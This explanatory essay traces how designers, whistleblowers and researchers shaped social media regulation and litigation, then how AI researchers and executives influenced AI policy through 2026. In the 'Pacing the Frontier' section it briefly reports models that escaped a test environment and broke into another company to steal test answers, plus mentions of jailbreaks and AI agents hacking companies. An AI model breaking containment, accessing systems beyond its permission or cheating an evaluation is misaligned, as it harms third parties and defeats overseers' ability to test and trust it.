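Social media companies own most of the data that people need to study their effects, so they can often decide who learns what. The scientists who traced illegal CFC-11, by contrast, could sample the air without a manufacturer's permission. Three groups of experts have tried to influence social media companies: designers and engineers who left and criticised what they had built, staff who measured harm from inside, and outside researchers who needed the companies' data.

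By 2026 these experts had contributed to new laws, large court awards and a $17 billion settlement. Most of these results came years after the evidence and did little to change how platforms rank posts, the design choice most of the critics disputed.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

A platform can show the newest posts first. Most large platforms instead predict how likely each user is to like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each post, and put the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Companies want more engagement because active users come back and see more advertisements.

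In 2018 Facebook began measuring its success with a point system. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described the system using internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. In the example below, a feed ranks posts only by their expected points from a user. The percentages are invented chances that the user will take each action.

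| Action | Points | Friend's holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Expected points | | 0.45 | 1.25 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the political post ranks far above it because people argue in the comments. Facebook's real system was more complicated and adjusted the points according to how closely people were connected. Ranking also has advantages. A newest-first feed favours whoever posts most often, and a company can use ranking to push spam down.

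### The designers who left

In 2013 Tristan Harris, a designer at Google, made a slide deck asking colleagues to distract users less. He recalled in a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship programme (STVP, 2024) that he sent it to about ten people. The next morning 150 people had it open at once, and later that day 450 did. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, heard about it in three meetings. Google gave Harris a job as a design ethicist, but he left in 2016 to campaign from outside under the slogan "time well spent".

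Several people who had helped build Facebook voiced concerns in late 2017. Sean Parker, its first president, said the founders had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". Chamath Palihapitiya, who had led its user growth, said he felt "tremendous guilt". Justin Rosenstein, who helped create the like button, worried about the psychological effects of constant phone use. Facebook responded that Palihapitiya had left more than six years earlier, when it was a very different company. That was a fair point about his knowledge of the current product. Having left, he also could not put pressure on the company by refusing to work.

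These critics did change how companies talked. According to a Deutsche Telekom biography of Harris, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted "time well spent" as a design goal in January 2018. Within months, Apple and Google announced tools that let people monitor and limit their phone use. *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*, a page that hosts the 2013 slides, presents Google's tools as the culmination of five years of thinking that began with Harris.

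Given the shared vocabulary, he probably had some influence. But Google had known about his argument for five years and acted only when the whole industry faced public anger, much of it over Russian interference in the 2016 American election. The tools were also optional and cheap, and they did not change how posts were ranked.

### What Facebook's staff found in 2018

In 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the stream each user sees, with the stated aim of improving people's wellbeing. Zuckerberg said the feed would promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing of videos and news. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and they did. A less publicised motive was that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and managers feared that users might eventually leave.

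According to an internal note reported by CNN, staff built the first version of the formula in just over a month. The company responded that the change was based on a good deal of research and that it had tested various versions before launch.

In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse. The scientists also found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula rewarded. In April 2019 two researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team had gone from half negative posts to 80 percent negative and blamed the formula. Outside the company, Nieman Lab described tracking data in which articles on divisive subjects had risen and the "angry" reaction dominated many pages, though it noted that such material might have spread anyway.

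One data scientist on the staff proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others focused on a part of the formula that promoted a post if the system predicted that people further down a chain of shares would share it or comment on it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for posts about politics and health reduced false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020.

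The team then asked to extend the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, the team's leader, briefed Zuckerberg and wrote to colleagues in April 2020 that he didn't think the company "could go broad". She added that he was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it materially reduced the meaningful-interactions score. Staff could therefore get restrictions on some subjects, and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, but not one that threatened the score the company used to judge its own performance.

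Facebook's spokesman denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions, which in the United States had been growing for decades. The internal research doesn't refute this denial, because it shows that publishers and political parties changed what they posted, not that Facebook made voters more hostile to one another.

### Haugen, Béjar and later whistleblowers

The public learned about this research because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation, copied thousands of pages before leaving Facebook in 2021. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the financial regulator. In October she told a Senate subcommittee that the company had repeatedly put profit before safety. She asked for an expert regulator, more access to company data, and a change in the law to make platforms liable for their ranking decisions. She preferred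 chronological feeds and opposed breaking the company up.

The most damaging document concerned Instagram, which Facebook owned. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for most of the other problems in the survey, more of the girls who had them said Instagram helped than said it harmed. The survey recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect and did not measure the effect itself. Even so, within two weeks of the report Facebook paused its plan for an Instagram for children under 13. Critics had already opposed that plan for months, so the timing is good evidence that the leak influenced the decision.

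Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, had helped design a different survey, about users' specific experiences in the previous week. About one in eight respondents aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in that week. Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other executives on the day Haugen testified, and told the Senate in 2023 that they had failed to act. Among other things, he wanted teenagers to have an easy way to report such advances and companies to be required to publish survey results like his.

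Leaks can also make companies more careful about what they study. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage had researched virtual reality at Meta (Facebook's name since late 2021). In September 2025 they told senators that company lawyers had screened and suppressed research on harm to children after Haugen's disclosures. Meta denied this. If they are right, Haugen's disclosures left later insiders with less to disclose. AI companies now face similar questions about protecting staff who report dangers.

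Even when nobody suppresses staff research, its lack of independence is also a weakness. Jennifer Grygiel of Syracuse University told Fortune (2019) that nothing at Facebook could be truly independent while Zuckerberg controlled the company. Her objection applies most strongly to reassuring findings. Findings that embarrass a company are more believable when its own researchers produce them, which helps explain why the leaked documents carried so much weight.

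### Outside researchers lose access

Cryptographers can test a published encryption method without anyone's permission. Some researchers have tried to study social media platforms the same way. A team at New York University recruited volunteers whose browsers copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook closed the researchers' accounts, saying they had broken its privacy rules.

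Most researchers relied on access that companies offered voluntarily, and they lost much of it in 2023 and 2024. Twitter had let academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, it ended free research access and reportedly charged $42,000 a month or more for large collections. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, held more data in some respects but was open only to approved applicants, which excluded most newsrooms.

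The Stanford Internet Observatory, which tracked false rumours about elections and vaccines, shrank under political and legal pressure. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor conservatives, and it faced subpoenas and lawsuits. By June 2024 most of its leading staff had left. Stanford denied that it was closing the group and said that work on child safety would continue. Losing company data makes research harder, and this pressure also made it expensive and politically risky for a university to host the researchers.

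### The 2020 election studies

Researchers' most ambitious attempt to work with a company began before the 2020 American election. Meta let a team of outside academics design experiments on users who agreed to take part. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers' contents, but Meta's staff handled the raw data.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first feed for about three months. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes hardly changed. This gives little support to critics who recommend chronological feeds, though three months is short compared with the years people spend on these platforms. The experiment also changed only some users' feeds while publishers kept writing for everyone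 else's, so it could not test the staff's 2018 finding that ranking changed what parties and publishers posted.

Two disputes followed publication in 2023. Michael Wagner, whom the project had engaged as an independent observer, judged the research sound but described it as independence "by permission". Meta's staff knew what data existed, while the academics could ask only about data they had heard of. In 2024 another group of researchers pointed out that Meta had used emergency measures against election misinformation while the experiment was running. They estimated that these measures had cut views of untrustworthy news by about a quarter, so the ranked feed in the experiment showed less of it than usual. The original team replied that its comparison was valid for the system in use at the time. That is true, but the comparison doesn't show how the ordinary system would have performed.

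Researchers have since found a way to run some experiments on social media feeds without the companies' permission. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, a team led by Tiziano Piccardi used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers on X (formerly Twitter). Showing people fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days made them feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. However, a browser extension doesn't give researchers access to the company's data on its users, and it can't reach people who only use the phone app.

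### The European right to data

The European Union made access a legal duty. Its Digital Services Act covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for public data directly. Since October 2025 they have also been able to request data that is not public, in several steps:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which for most large platforms is Ireland's. The project must study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to minors or elections, and the researcher must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure.
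2. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't hold the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.
4. The regulator settles the matter, and the company must provide access by the date in the final request.

Companies have resisted giving researchers access to data. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to get even public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The procedure is also slow, so an election campaign may be over before researchers studying it get a decision from the regulator.

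Academics had asked for this right, and the Commission included it in its first draft in December 2020, before Haugen left Facebook, so her leak cannot be the reason it was there. In the United States, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, helped draft a similar bill, which senators announced two months after Haugen testified. Congress had Haugen's evidence but never passed the bill.

### Do experts agree about the harm?

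By then the political debate had moved from misinformation to teenagers' mental health, where researchers disagree more about the facts. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s. His book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) brought this argument to a large audience.

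Other psychologists think the evidence is much weaker. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing. Haidt and his allies object that such analyses combine social media with television, and girls with boys, which hides a stronger link between social media and girls' depression. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replies that young people who are already depressed may use social media more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the population.

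Experiments help show whether social media affects wellbeing. In a 2018 experiment, economists paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' wellbeing improved slightly. Lawyers for American school districts allege that Meta shelved a 2020 project after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta says the project's method was flawed. Neither experiment tested children.

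The sceptics' case is strongest against the claim that social media explains a national rise in depression. It is much weaker against Béjar's survey, because a 14-year-old who receives a sexual message from a stranger has been harmed whether or not average wellbeing falls. Policymakers often treated the rise in depression and the harm to individual users as one problem, although the remedies differ.

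### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn led the hearings with Haugen and introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later. It would give platforms a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The leaked documents are the best explanation for the bill's timing. Parents whose children had died did much of the lobbying that kept the bill under consideration. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it.

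In June 2026 the House passed its own bill by 267 to 117. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the bill would require only that platforms have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Blumenthal and Blackburn opposed it as too weak. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved their version (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026), but the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

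Neither bill closely follows what the experts asked for. The first draft of the Senate bill gave approved researchers access to company data, but later versions replaced this with officially commissioned studies. The duty of care also depends on knowing which features cause depression, and psychologists disagree about that. Free-speech groups fear that companies would respond by removing lawful material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects even the House bill to push platforms into checking everyone's age.

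### Australia's minimum age

Australia acted faster and went further. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The requirement took effect in December 2025.

Parents and newspapers campaigned for the age limit, and both main parties supported it. Haidt's influence is unusually easy to trace, because the premier of South Australia, Peter Malinauskas, has said that he took up the issue after his wife read *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something. More than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter against the plan, calling a ban too blunt and urging the government to make platforms safer for children instead. Like Truman when he decided on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, the government could follow the experts who agreed with it and disregard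 the rest.

The law also leaves the design of the platforms alone. A 16-year-old who opens an account can get the same ranked feed as before.

### The trials over harm to minors

American courts produced the largest changes. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for a 20-year-old woman in Los Angeles challenged the platforms' design instead, including infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. Harris and other former designers had criticised these features for years. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

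The companies insisted that no one had scientifically proved that social media causes mental illness. The jury instead had to decide whether the plaintiff's use of the platforms was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties. It also saw internal documents, including one with the line that to win teenagers the company "must bring them in as tweens". Such documents can show what executives knew and wanted, even if they can't settle the dispute between Haidt and Odgers.

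The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added a $567 million fund for mental health and other services and limited users under 18 in the state to 90 hours a month. Education Week (2026) reported that it was unclear how well his measures would work.

Biedscheid refused the state's request to order a redesign of Meta's recommendation algorithms, PPC Land (2026) reported. He reasoned that changes to industry-wide features such as infinite scroll "require legislative or executive branch action" and that imposing them on Meta alone could damage it unfairly (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). But he required Meta to keep its Content Library open to outside researchers and gave university review boards, rather than the company, control over access,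 according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*. He also ordered Meta to keep Instagram messages free of end-to-end encryption, which most cryptographers would advise against.

The biggest case came from a coalition of states. The states' investigation followed the *Journal*'s 2021 reports, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), and 29 states sued in 2023. The lawsuit let them demand far more of Meta's internal research than Haugen had copied. Meta tried to keep Béjar from testifying, but the judge called this a "Hail Mary" attempt to exclude a strong witness, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*. Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta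 Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The leaked research contributed to a settlement five years later, but only because prosecutors could compel more evidence and seek enormous penalties. The states initially submitted a calculation that put the maximum at about $1.4 trillion, which Meta challenged. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, compared with revenue of $201 billion in 2025. About 30 percent of that payment depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms and making matching payments.

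The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. These users get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide the number of likes and answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The reporting rule is close to what Béjar had wanted. An independent auditor will check compliance.

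Teenagers can also choose a feed that isn't personalised, but the ranked one remains the default. This is a serious limitation because most people never change a default. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that Meta can continue using data about teenagers' behaviour to keep them on its apps.

California's legislature had already gone further by restricting personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Meta has accepted limits on when and how long teenagers use its products, but it challenged the feed restrictions in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), defending the ranking that its own data scientists had tried to change in 2020.

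## AI researchers and government policy since ChatGPT

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI researchers had testified to the US Senate, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration about the technology's risks. Governments have since adopted several of the researchers' ideas about reporting and testing, but almost nothing that would make companies train their next models more slowly.

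Four kinds of expert have taken part in AI policy debates, and they often want different things. Academic scientists include the best-known advocates of binding limits, such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, but also some of the firmest opponents. Company employees know the most about unreleased models. Executives usually want rules that their own companies could accept. Government evaluators want access to models before release so they can test them.

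AI companies keep replacing their models, so most of the researchers' requests concern unreleased ones. But the researchers are still at a disadvantage, because companies will train the next model by default unless somebody stops them.

### Two open letters in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies didn't agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

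No company paused after a March 2023 open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail. Some academics who study AI's present harms, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that it exaggerated what the systems could do. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company within four months.

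The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were giving up experiments of their own, whereas most of the people who signed in 2023 were asking someone else to stop. Hardly any leaders of AI companies apart from Musk supported the letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

Those leaders did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, which the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published in May, did not ask them to stop developing AI. TIME reported that the signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. The center says on its page for the *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss.

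The statement's success is hard to judge because it requested no particular policy. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had met the three executives six days before it appeared, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. Their warnings probably contributed to that decision, but Sunak also wanted Britain to be a leader in AI.

### Who defined the problem for the Senate

Altman had testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks before the extinction statement and asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models. That September the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a framework that included licensing, but Congress never passed it.

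In her study of the subcommittee's six hearings, Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses kept repeating and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and it should advance American values against Chinese ones. She argues that these ideas ruled out strong regulation before anyone had properly debated it. Blumenthal, for example, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said he didn't expect a pause because companies were in a gold rush.

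The transcripts show that senators and companies shared these ideas, but they are weaker evidence that the senators got them from the companies. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and Nvidia's chief scientist used the same image two hearings later. One of the largest estimates of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who had signed the pause letter. He, Bengio and Amodei were the witnesses at the second hearing, where Blumenthal dismissed a pause. The senators had heard from two eminent supporters of a pause, Russell and Bengio, and still believed that competition would prevent one.

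Companies had a clearer advantage in Brussels. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites a count of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. The writer lobbies for safety rules and wants donors to pay for more of that work, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss. Companies still didn't get everything they wanted, since the AI Act that the EU passed in 2024 imposes duties on makers of the largest models.

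### The summit, the report and Biden's order

Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. Britain set up the first government institute to test frontier models, and the United States announced its own. Companies voluntarily let these institutes examine some models before release, but neither institute could block a release.

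The governments at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. The arrangement resembles that of the ozone assessments, except that no treaty requires governments to reconsider their rules when a new edition comes out.

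Requiring so many experts to agree may also soften the message. When Bengio announced an update in October 2025, the campaigner Connor Leahy complained that it left out superintelligence, extinction and loss of control. CeSIA's head quotes the complaint approvingly and admits that his organisation once removed a page about such risks from its website to look more respectable.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required companies to tell the government about their safety tests if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used. Officials could not have written such a threshold without technical advice. Biden had met executives and researchers that year, but his deputy chief of staff told AP that a *Mission: Impossible* film had also added to the president's worries.

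President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised to do so in its 2024 platform, and no new finding about AI prompted the decision. The government kept the American testing institute but in June renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they neglected these duties and a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

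The bill divided every group of experts except the government evaluators, who stayed out of the argument. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, while two other well-known AI scientists, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, opposed it. OpenAI, Meta and Google objected, but more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Amodei wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

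Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He argued that the bill regulated models based on their size, so it covered large models used for harmless tasks and ignored smaller ones that might be dangerous. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on AI policy. Its report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting dangerous incidents. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, included all three. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

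The match between the report and SB 53 is good evidence that the report influenced the law's content. But Newsom picked his advisers after rejecting the costlier bill, and at least one of them had opposed it. The advisers helped him decide what a less demanding law should contain.

Even light-touch state laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) explains. The sponsors of three state laws opposed this approach in September 2026 in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot".

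### Washington starts to intervene

The Trump administration came to office opposed to regulating AI. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this pushed the administration to change course and act as the industry's gatekeeper.

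Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a version on 2 June. A briefing from the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes this version as scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical.

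The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly created no power to require licences.

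Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect as a licence. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. The directive reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards (RANE, *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

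Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the technical case for the suspension. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. American officials, Britain's testing institute and private firms had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures.

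The government relaxed the controls after about two weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

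One critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials acted less out of fear of Fable than to punish Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But OpenAI received similar treatment two weeks later, which suggests that this was not the whole explanation. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry even missed Biden's approach.

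The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, which makes it hard for outside experts to advise on the rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models it covered.

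### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. A week later, employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

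AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta feared that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond human control, and that no company could safely slow down alone. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies wanted a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules.

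A copy of the letter's launch-day signature list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August. An early breakdown, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter as part of *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of the staff listed on LinkedIn. These percentages understate the letter's support among senior researchers, because many of the listed staff do no research and the signers included several chief scientists.

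The staff letter also had management's support. Amodei signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Altman had also talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. This backing made the request harder to ignore but less independent of the companies.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt, accused the signers of understating the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would kill people, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate, so that people with different views could sign. But it also meant that a government could do very little and still say it had responded.

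*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the United States adopt rules to slow its own AI companies before seeking an international agreement. It argued that this would slow Chinese companies too, because the American models they could copy from or steal would be less capable.

The government heard the opposite advice that same week. On 24 July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, had published a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent safety-based restrictions. OpenAI later signed the companies' letter too. A model that anyone can download is much harder to pace, so officials could reasonably wonder which request OpenAI cared about more.

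### The White House accord and the Paris Call

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. The administration responded on 29 September, when Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

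Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. According to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The accord was a response to the summer's alarm, and under its reported terms each company checks itself. The staff had requested tools for slowing every leading company together, across borders, but the reported terms don't include them.

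Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, so the agreement could not control the pace of frontier AI development.

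### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Later in November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

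Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry gets the government to write rules for the industry's own benefit. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of the same thing in 2023.

A safety rule can protect large companies from competition if it costs every company the same amount. Suppose the required tests cost $10 million for each model. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on testing a model, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20 percent. The start-up might give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

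This objection applies better to some of Amodei's ideas than to others. A waiting period would restrain the companies with the strongest models without keeping start-ups out of the market. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. A crackdown would directly protect the company's sales, whatever its effect on safety.

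OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, even though it exempted cheaper models and therefore most start-ups. Their opposition doesn't fit well with the theory that heavy regulation reliably helps large developers. LeCun and Sacks, who were among the accusers, had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models and would have suffered from limits on doing so, and Sacks is a technology investor.

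A company can also profit from a justified rule. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs by selling substitutes at higher prices, and CFCs were destroying ozone. Officials could check DuPont's position against independent measurements of the atmosphere. Claims about frontier models are harder to check because much of the evidence belongs to the companies that built them.

Executives such as Hassabis and Amodei are awkward advisers on AI policy because they are technical experts who also run businesses. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, and Amodei led research on OpenAI's early language models, so both can judge technical questions that most politicians can't. Basu reported in September that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". When an executive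 calls for regulation, politicians can't tell how much of the advice reflects expertise and how much reflects business interests. Amodei's plan includes guaranteed access to the models for evaluators, which would give officials a way to check the advice.

### Public opinion and the midterm elections

Americans grew more worried about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The two open letters came out between those surveys, but so did much other news about ChatGPT, and people were trying it for themselves. Researchers kept issuing warnings over the next two years, yet Pew's figure was still about 50 percent in 2025, which suggests the warnings alone didn't change many people's minds.

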